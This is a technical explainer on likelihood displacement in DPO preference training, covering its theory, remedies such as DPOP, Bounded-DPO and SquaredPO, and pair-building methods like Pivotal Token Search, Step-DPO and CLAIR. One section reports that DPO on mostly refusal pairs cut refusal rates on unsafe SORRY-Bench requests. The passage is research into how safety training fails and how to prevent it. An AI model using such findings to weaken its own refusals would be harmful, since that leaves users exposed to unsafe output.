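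Suppose the chosen completion has the word "positive" where the rejected one has "negative", and "sentiment" comes next in both. The policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", and the rest goes to one other word. DPO pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1 for the chosen completion and down by 0.2 for the rejected one. If both updates apply to the same logits, the net change is −0.1 for "sentiment" and +0.1 for the other word. The log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen completion therefore falls by 0.02.

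If "positive" and "negative" had equal probabilities, the log-probability of "positive" would rise by 1 on the same scale. The drops in log-probability across fifty later tokens like "sentiment" would cancel that gain, and a longer ending would make the whole chosen completion less likely. The loss lowers the probability of good words because they were slightly harder to predict in the rejected text.

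Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen log-probability rose when each completion was a single word. It fell when both completions continued with the same words after the label, and it fell further when this shared ending was longer. The two gradients also became more similar as the shared ending grew. However, the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall with either ending. Yuan and colleagues think the approximation for one small step may be too loose. The condition explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts when the effect occurs.

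### How preferring "No" to "Never" raised "Yes"

A shared ending cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement in completions of one token. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model responded with one word of agreement or disagreement. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then trained each with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

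| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
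| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as a lowercase version or one with a space in front. When the two words had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning. These experiments show that displacement does not require limited model capacity, training on many examples or many tokens at once, or initial fine-tuning, which earlier work had proposed as causes.

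The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. Each vocabulary token $v$ has a list of weights in the final layer, $W_v$, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of $W_v$ with the hidden representation of the context. If DPO changed only the final layer, it would raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, as with free logits. But DPO also changes the hidden representation, which moves every logit at once:

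$$\Delta z_v \propto \langle W_v,\, W_c - W_r \rangle.$$

Suppose, for example, that each unembedding is a single number measuring how strongly a word expresses denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. The training direction is "No" minus "Never", which is −0.5. The logit of "No" changes by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both logits fall while that of "Yes" rises. This happens because the subtraction cancels the features that "No" and "Never" share, leaving a direction that points away from denial.

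Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster when the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens have a larger inner product, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point more strongly in the direction $W_c - W_r$. In the GPT-2 test, however, the chosen completion, a single word, gained probability, so the outcome depends on the model and the words.

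### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer completions, the hidden representations of the two texts also matter. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen completion, and let $S_r$ be the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \|S_c\|^2.$$

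The first term estimates how much training against the rejected completion also lowers the likelihood of the chosen one, and the second estimates how much training toward the chosen completion raises it. The score therefore has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed representations in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen completion will become less likely.

The substitution omits the coefficient that the full theorem gives every pair of positions. This coefficient lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one. Computing the score then takes one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

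To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then trained a separate model on each group. For every model tested, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen completions became more likely in the lowest-scoring group and much less likely in the highest-scoring group.

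Neither the number of edits between the completions nor the similarity of their final hidden representations alone predicted displacement in the same test. This doesn't refute the analysis of shared endings. The two answers in an UltraFeedback pair usually differ by much more than a few tokens, so that mechanism may have had little influence in any of the groups.

The score depends on length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden representations from different completions were positive, so a longer rejected completion tends to raise the score. When Razin and colleagues later used the score to filter data, they normalized it for length.

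### Training that made a model refuse less

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undermine safety training. They took Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained as assistants, and tried to make them refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

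After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. The models already refused most requests before DPO, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. As with "No" and "Never", DPO compared two answers with nearly the same meaning, and probability moved from refusals to compliance.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The removed pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on only one of these kinds also reduced refusals, so the pairs of harmful answers contributed to the problem too.

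The experiment is strong evidence that displacement can do harm, although its data were unusually one-sided. The models were trained only to refuse, and most of the pairs gave no information about whether refusing was better than complying. Filtering also discards most of the comparisons, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that even very similar pairs contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the policy and checks whether each one raises the chosen completion's probability and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update, without applying a margin loss to the similar pairs.

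*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also keeps the difficult pairs. Its method accounts for each pair's difficulty during training, and it beat two of the loss changes described below when used to train Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The danger of training on similar pairs also complicates the advice to build pairs that differ as little as possible.

### The squeezing effect

The gradient condition describes when the chosen completion's probability falls, but not where that probability goes. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied how training on one example changes a model's predictions for other responses, and found what they call the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes it as probability moving from almost all responses to the one that was already most likely.

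The softmax function produces this effect when training pushes down a token that is already very unlikely. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the rejected token's probability is close to zero. As shown earlier, a push against the rejected token raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability, here by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 units. The logarithm of the normalizing sum rises by

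$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54.$$

The three log-probabilities therefore change by +0.16, −0.34 and −0.44. Only the most likely token becomes more likely, even though the update pushed down a fourth token that already had almost no probability.

The result is different if the rejected token is likely. If its probability is 0.5 and two other tokens have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, the same kind of push raises the log-probabilities of those two by 0.46 and 0.26, respectively. Similarly, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that already has a low probability under the model.

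At the branch point, the push for the chosen token cancels these effects on the other logits. The rejected tail has no opposing push, so squeezing can happen there and affect the chosen completion through the shared parameters. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* notes in its abstract that running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. This is expected because rejected completions become less likely as training continues, and pushing down completions that are already unlikely causes more squeezing.

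*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained to prefer better code. The probabilities of all the tracked responses fell, and those of the rejected response and its close variants fell most, while the probability of the model's most likely output rose.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a related explanation. They calculated that the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected completion's probability, divided by its slope with respect to the chosen one's, equals

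$$-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}.$$

As the rejected completion becomes unlikely, the slope of the loss with respect to its probability grows without limit, and the researchers conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected text. But training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. When the chain rule converts these slopes into parameter gradients, it multiplies each by the completion's own probability. This cancels the unlimited growth and leaves the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$ with the same coefficient, $\beta w$, as in the original formula. A rejected completion can still have a larger gradient because its tokens are less likely, but the difference is limited.

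Their simulation is still informative. A small network learned preferences over ten possible responses to each of four prompts. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while responses that weren't in the pairs became more likely. The effect was mild when both responses in a pair started out fairly likely, as they would be if the policy had written them. This is consistent with the arithmetic of squeezing and is one reason to use on-policy pairs. But such pairs don't always prevent the problem, since the pairs in the refusal experiment were also the models' own answers.

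### Fine-tuning on the chosen answers first

Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a fall is often what successful training should produce. Their argument concerns the final policy instead of the individual steps. For completions drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward under any policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

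A KL divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so this average falls below zero as soon as training changes the policy. For example, suppose the reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and training raises the better answer to 80% and lowers the other to 20%. The log-ratios are then +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22.

The rejected completions could account for the whole decrease, so the identity alone does not require the chosen ones to become less likely. But developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen completions before DPO. If that model has learned their distribution exactly, the chosen completions are typical samples from it, so their average implicit reward must fall.

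In the Reddit summarization runs, the implicit rewards of both completions fell when fine-tuning came first. Without it, their average showed little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero. Fine-tuning therefore strongly affects the outcome in practice, though displacement also occurred without it in the single-word experiments. A model fine-tuned briefly on the chosen answers matches their distribution only roughly, so the identity doesn't predict how far any particular answer will fall.

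### Adding a term for the chosen completion

The most direct remedy adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen completion, its negative log-likelihood, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) list Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with such a term.

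The chosen gradient $g_c$ now has a coefficient of $\beta w + \alpha$, while $g_r$ keeps its coefficient of $\beta w$. In the approximation for one small step, the chosen completion falls only if

$$\langle g_c, g_r\rangle > \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta w}\right)\|g_c\|^2.$$

With a beta of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 1 and a starting weight $w$ of 0.5, the factor in the bracket is 21, so the chosen completion's probability is far less likely to fall. The drawback is that the supervised term starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's own push on the chosen completion, and its relative strength grows as $w$ shrinks. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that small values of $\alpha$ did not correct the problem, while large ones moved the policy far from the reference model.

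In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals but did not raise them as much as filtering the data did. The term makes the chosen completion more likely but leaves the misleading comparison in the data.

DPOP, or DPO-Positive, applies a penalty only when it is needed. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after observing falls in pairs that were a few edits apart. It replaces the margin inside the DPO loss with

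$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big).$$

The last term is zero as long as the chosen completion is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. If it becomes less likely, the term multiplies the weight on the gradient of its log-probability by $1 + \lambda$.

DPOP gives different losses to two outcomes that have the same loss under DPO. In the example from the first section, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a DPO loss of 0.55, and so did log-ratios of −2 and −5. With a beta of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 5, the DPOP loss is still 0.55 in the first case but 1.10 in the second. Yuan and colleagues trained models on the Reddit summaries with DPOP and three other losses that directly reward the chosen completion's probability, and that probability rose consistently with all four.

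Cho and colleagues object that DPOP still lets the policy reduce the loss just by making the rejected completion less likely. In their small simulation, DPOP kept the chosen completion's probability from falling, but in one case that probability barely changed while unseen completions became more likely.

### Limiting the reward for suppressing rejected text

Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the policy can gain from the rejected completion. Their loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for that completion with a mixture:

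$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x).$$

With the preferred $\lambda$ of 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Reducing the rejected completion's probability to zero therefore increases the difference between the log-ratios by only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen completion more likely.

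The bound also limits how far the chosen completion's probability can fall. The difference starts at zero. If every step reduces the loss, the difference stays positive, so the chosen log-ratio never falls below −0.69 and the chosen completion keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a single pair, and real training does not reduce the loss on every pair at every step.

The researchers compared the losses on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

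| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but beat the next-best loss in the table by less than a point. IFEval has only 541 instructions and each result comes from one training run, so the ranking is uncertain.

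The bound may also remove too much of the contrast between long completions. The coefficient of $g_r$ contains the factor $\lambda \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) / \pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x)$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, this factor starts at 0.5 and is below 0.01 once the rejected log-ratio reaches −5. A 200-token completion reaches that point when its tokens lose an average of 0.025 in log-probability. After that, the model learns almost entirely from the chosen completion.

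*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also weakens the push against rejected completions, by an amount that depends on the current probabilities of both completions in the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability from shifting to other completions. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rapid movement in directions where the loss curves steeply. It keeps the loss unchanged and uses an optimizer that avoids those directions.

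### Losses designed to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, went back to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. They replaced it with a general penalty,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The ordinary KL penalty uses $f(t) = t \log t$. The derivation of a DPO-style loss also works for other functions, provided the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. The implicit reward becomes $\beta f'(t)$.

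The researchers proved that the resulting loss is the same whether the penalty applies to all completions or only to those in the dataset. A penalty on only the dataset's completions pulls each ratio $t$ toward the value at which $f$ is lowest. For the KL penalty, that value is $1/e$, or about 0.37. If some completion outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this narrower penalty gives the dataset's completions, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of their reference probabilities. To avoid this, $f$ must be lowest at a value of $t$ that is 1 or above.

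Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The implicit reward becomes

$$\beta\, \frac{\log t}{t}.$$

This is the DPO reward with beta divided by $t$. If the chosen completion's probability halves, its effective beta doubles, which the researchers expect to resist further decline. The loss might also help because the pair weight shrinks after a much smaller change in probability, so training stops pushing the two completions apart sooner. With a beta of 0.1, a rejected completion with a log-ratio of −3 has an implicit reward of −0.3 under DPO but about −6 under SquaredPO.

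Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries for up to four passes. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did in longer training, but its win rate against the untrained model was only 51%. The test is therefore better evidence that SquaredPO prevents harm than that it learns successfully. After one pass of training, the two methods scored almost the same on two general benchmarks.

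Chosen completions still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of those whose probability fell during the first pass of DPO, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on $f$ is necessary to prevent displacement, but left open whether it is sufficient.

### When a fall is harmless

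Lowering the probability of one exact text doesn't necessarily make the model worse. A long answer already has a tiny probability, so the model would almost never have reproduced it word for word. If its log-probability drops from −100 to −110, the effect on users depends on whether the answers that gained probability are as good. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, since DPO has improved many models there.

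Shi and colleagues examined this in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained with DPO and two similar losses. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other assistants. The best results usually came from intermediate values of the chosen completions' probability and of the gap between chosen and rejected completions, not from the highest values of either. A slightly lower probability for chosen completions went with more varied answers and better performance on new prompts.

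Models that gave the chosen completions higher probabilities recalled facts more accurately on two sets of trivia-style questions. A moderate fall in these probabilities may therefore suit open-ended requests better than questions with one correct answer.

Shi and colleagues identified two signs that the chosen completion's likelihood has fallen too far. The first is a drop in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, over the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO, this entropy rose at first as the model gave plausible alternatives more probability. When it began to fall, the model was concentrating on other tokens at the expense of those in the chosen completions, and its win rate often started to decline at about the same time. The second sign is a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the model choose odd tokens more often and can lead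 it to mix languages. Developers can monitor both signs during training and stop early.

Whether a fall in the chosen completion's likelihood is harmful also depends on where the completion came from. Yuan and colleagues point out that it may be close to ideal, such as a verified math solution or an answer from a much stronger model. In that case, the policy should learn to produce it, so a fall is harmful. If the chosen completion is merely the better of two samples from the policy, making both less likely may improve the policy, provided that better completions become more likely. The preference loss doesn't show whether that has happened, because it is computed only from the two completions in the pair.

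## Building pairs that differ where it matters

DPO learns only from the two completions in each pair, so developers can change what it learns by choosing which texts to pair, without changing the loss. Several methods build pairs that share much of their text but differ in a part that affects quality, such as a single token, one step of a solution or a set of edits to an answer.

### Pivotal Token Search

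Abdin and colleagues developed Pivotal Token Search (PTS) to address their own objection to full-length pairs. PTS finds the tokens that most change a model's chance of success and builds pairs from those tokens alone.

The search starts from a question, a complete answer and an oracle, which is any automatic check of correctness. The oracle can compare the final answer with the known one for mathematics, or run a set of tests for code. To estimate the chance of success from a given point in the answer, PTS has the model continue from that point many times and counts how many continuations pass the check.

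A recursive procedure then locates the changes by comparing the estimated chance of success before and after a segment of the answer. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the procedure discards the segment. Otherwise it splits the segment and repeats the comparison on each part, until only single tokens remain. A token is pivotal if it changes the chance of success by more than the threshold.

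Suppose that one token decides the outcome of a 256-token solution. PTS estimates the chance of success at the start and at each of eight midpoints. At 100 continuations per estimate, that takes 900 continuations, compared with 25,600 for an estimate at every position. But PTS can miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel out. If one token raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% and a later one lowers it to 50% again, a segment that contains both shows no change, and the search discards it. PTS is certain to find every pivotal token only when the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout the answer.

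Using fewer continuations saves computation but makes the estimates less reliable. If a token has no effect and the true chance of success is 50%, two estimates from 20 continuations each still differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time. With 100 continuations each, this happens about 0.6% of the time.

Pivotal token search (PTS) builds preference pairs whose prompt is the question plus the text before the pivotal token. Each completion is a single token, with the chosen one raising the chance of success and the rejected one lowering it. Both tokens can come from continuations the search has already sampled. Because no text follows either token, the margin is beta times the change, relative to the reference model, in the gap between the two tokens' logits.

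The label records which token is better but not by how much. The threshold removes pairs with the smallest differences, but DPO gives the remaining pairs the same starting weight, whether their tokens lead to success 70% and 50% of the time or 90% and 10%.

Abdin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions. These limits suit a threshold of 20 points because a finished answer is either right or wrong, so its chance of success must move at least 20 points from where it started, although the change may be spread over many tokens.

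Some of the resulting pairs look arbitrary. In an answer to a physics question, "Given" could be followed by "the vibrational frequency" or "that the potential interactions". The pair consists only of "the" and "that". Neither word is a mistake, but the model solved the problem more often after "the".

### Results for phi-4

The first of phi-4's two rounds of DPO used the pivotal pairs, about 250,000 in all. Of these, 133,000 came from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from programming. The other 3,000 concerned safety and questions whose answers the model did not know. The second round used the full-length pairs that GPT-4o had labeled. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round alone.

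| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Full-length pairs only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
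| ArenaHard (answers judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The contrast is clearest on MATH, where nearly all the improvement came from the pivotal pairs. On ArenaHard, the full-length pairs did better, but the pivotal pairs still added 9.8 points without any judgment of style. The two rounds together gave the best scores on GPQA and ArenaHard, but neither round helped with following instructions.

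These results show that single-token pairs can improve a model, but they don't establish that the pairs work better because they are single tokens. The two rounds differed in their questions, number of pairs and kinds of labels. The oracle's correctness labels may explain much of the gain on MATH. A stricter control would use the same oracle to label full-length answers to the same questions.

The need for an oracle also limits where PTS applies. No automatic test can determine whether a letter of condolence is kind enough, and a language model acting as judge would add its own biases to every estimate.

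### Comparing one step of a solution

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to whole reasoning steps in *Step-DPO*. They observed that most wrong solutions to math problems start correctly, so ordinary DPO penalizes many correct steps too.

A Step-DPO pair has a correct opening followed by two versions of the next step. For example, a problem may ask how many books remain after someone removes 5 from three shelves of 8. Both versions follow the step "3 × 8 = 24". The chosen step is "24 − 5 = 19" and the rejected step is "24 + 5 = 29". If $q$ stands for the problem together with its correct opening steps, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the chosen and rejected steps, the loss for one pair is

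$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(q, s_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(q, s_r) \big).$$

Step-DPO's loss is the DPO loss with the shared opening steps added to the prompt. Its value would be the same if those steps were part of both completions, because the terms for a shared prefix cancel. Step-DPO is therefore ordinary DPO on solutions that stop after the first step where they differ.

Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such pairs in three stages. They had the model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first wrong step in each solution. The model continued from the correct steps before that error, and when a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen step. Some chosen steps needed checking, because a faulty step can still lead to a right answer by luck.

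The method raised the MATH accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.7%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 54.8% to 55.8%. A smaller experiment compared it with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

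The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.8-point advantage with the smaller model could easily be chance, but the 1.6-point advantage with the larger model is better evidence. This comparison also comes closer to testing pair construction than the phi-4 results do, because the starting model, the subject and the number of pairs stayed the same.

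Who writes the chosen step also seems to matter. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% when GPT-4 corrected the wrong steps and 55.8% when the model corrected them itself, though this difference is again small enough to be chance. Lai and colleagues attribute the lower score to the low probability of GPT-4's text under the model, which they say makes its gradients too weak. But by the earlier calculation, unlikely tokens get the strongest push on the logits. Another explanation may be that GPT-4's wording differs from the model's own in many irrelevant ways, and DPO learns those too.

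### Successors that find the steps automatically

Several later methods try to avoid relying on people or GPT-4 to find errors. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) criticize Step-DPO for this reliance and for ignoring every step except the first wrong one. They train a scoring model without human step labels and use its scores for all steps of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, describes tree search as a common alternative. The search tries several next steps from the same partial solution, estimates the value of each and pairs a high-value step with a low-value one. The survey also covers CausalFlow, which applies the idea to AI agents. It changes one step of a failed attempt to see whether that step caused the failure, then pairs the wrong step with a validated correction.

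*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline and labels steps much as PTS estimates success. It samples at least eight continuations from each step and trains a scoring model on the results. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate for any one step, but the scoring model can average over similar steps in different solutions.

*GPO* (2025) also trains from the critical steps of a solution, and its analysis explains what step-level pairs should teach. Define the advantage $A$ of a step as the reference model's expected reward after it, minus the expected reward before it. If both steps in a pair come from the reference model after the same opening, and the labels depend on their advantages, the best policy for DPO also maximizes

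$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \sum_i e^{A_i/\beta} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is now the $i$-th step. This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own steps, with more weight on those that improve its prospects. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between two steps that lead to success 70% and 50% of the time. Their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy takes the better step 88% of the time.

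That modest target depends on labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the worse step is sometimes preferred. PTS and Step-DPO instead always choose the better option. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the amount of training and the influence of other pairs limit how far the policy moves.

In *GPO*'s experiments, training from critical steps beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. The two largest gains each raised a score from 20.00 to 26.67, which would mean two more correct answers on a 30-question test. The results support training on important steps, but they don't replicate PTS, which isolates single tokens.

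A shared opening also doesn't guarantee that later tokens are directly comparable, because after two completions branch, even identical tokens have different contexts. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) pairs a short correct solution with longer correct ones and argues that DPO raises probabilities exactly at the positions where they differ, but this holds at most at the branch point.

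### Editing the losing answer

Most requests don't have an answer that divides into right and wrong steps. For these, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model answers first, then a stronger model improves that answer with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen completion and the original becomes the rejected one.

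In one example, Llama 3 8B Instruct miscounted the Parisian restaurants in its answer as two. GPT-4 Turbo changed the number to three, improved some other details and kept the general outline.

To test the method, the researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the on-policy dataset, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two answers from the Llama model. The off-policy dataset used answers from other models, with UltraFeedback's existing labels. In Stronger Preferred, the most informative control, the rejected answers came from the Llama model, as in CLAIR, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote each chosen answer from scratch.

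The researchers measured overlap as the share of distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both answers. They trained the Llama model for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change from the untrained model's score on these versions, in percentage points. APO-zero, their alternative to the DPO loss, explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

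| Dataset | Overlap | DPO, June / August | APO-zero, June / August | Fine-tuning on chosen answers, June / August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −1.6 / +0.9 |
| On-policy | 39% | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | −0.9 / +2.6 |
| Off-policy | 18% | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | −1.6 / +0.4 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | +0.5 / +2.7 |

The comparison with Stronger Preferred shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers worked better than fine-tuning on its revisions, but DPO did much worse with the fresh answers. So higher-quality chosen answers can't explain CLAIR's advantage over Stronger Preferred. In Stronger Preferred, every difference between the two models' styles also separates chosen from rejected, much as in the dataset where Huang and Goyal always chose the Gemma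 answer.

CLAIR compares less favorably with on-policy pairs. With the ordinary DPO loss, CLAIR did worse on the June questions and about the same on the August ones. It did better with APO-zero and with KTO-pair, another loss that pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above zero. The paper's largest gain, 7.65 points, comes from APO-zero at the best of 18 checkpoints on the June questions. The paper used the same questions to select that checkpoint and to measure its gain, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

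CLAIR's advantage over on-policy pairs may come mainly from the higher quality of its chosen answers, because the two answers in a CLAIR pair overlap only slightly more than those in an on-policy pair. Turning one answer into the other takes an average of 1,108 character edits in a CLAIR pair and 1,258 in an on-policy pair, so CLAIR's revisions were far from minimal. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that smaller revisions usually improve an answer less, and they leave open how much an editor should change.

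### Rewriting the loser toward the winner

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an existing preference pair. They give GPT-4 both answers and have it rewrite the losing one, changing only the undesirable parts and using the winning answer as a guide. The rewritten answer then replaces the original winner. Their full method, BMC, also changes the loss to give some tokens more weight, but they tested the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss as well.

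The experiments on question answering and mathematics used Llama 2 7B, with reference solutions as the original preferred completions and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The experiments on general instructions used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training data for ordinary DPO | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 | AlpacaEval, Mistral |
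|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Loser continues the winner's opening | 60.9 | 47.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| Rewritten loser over original loser | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |

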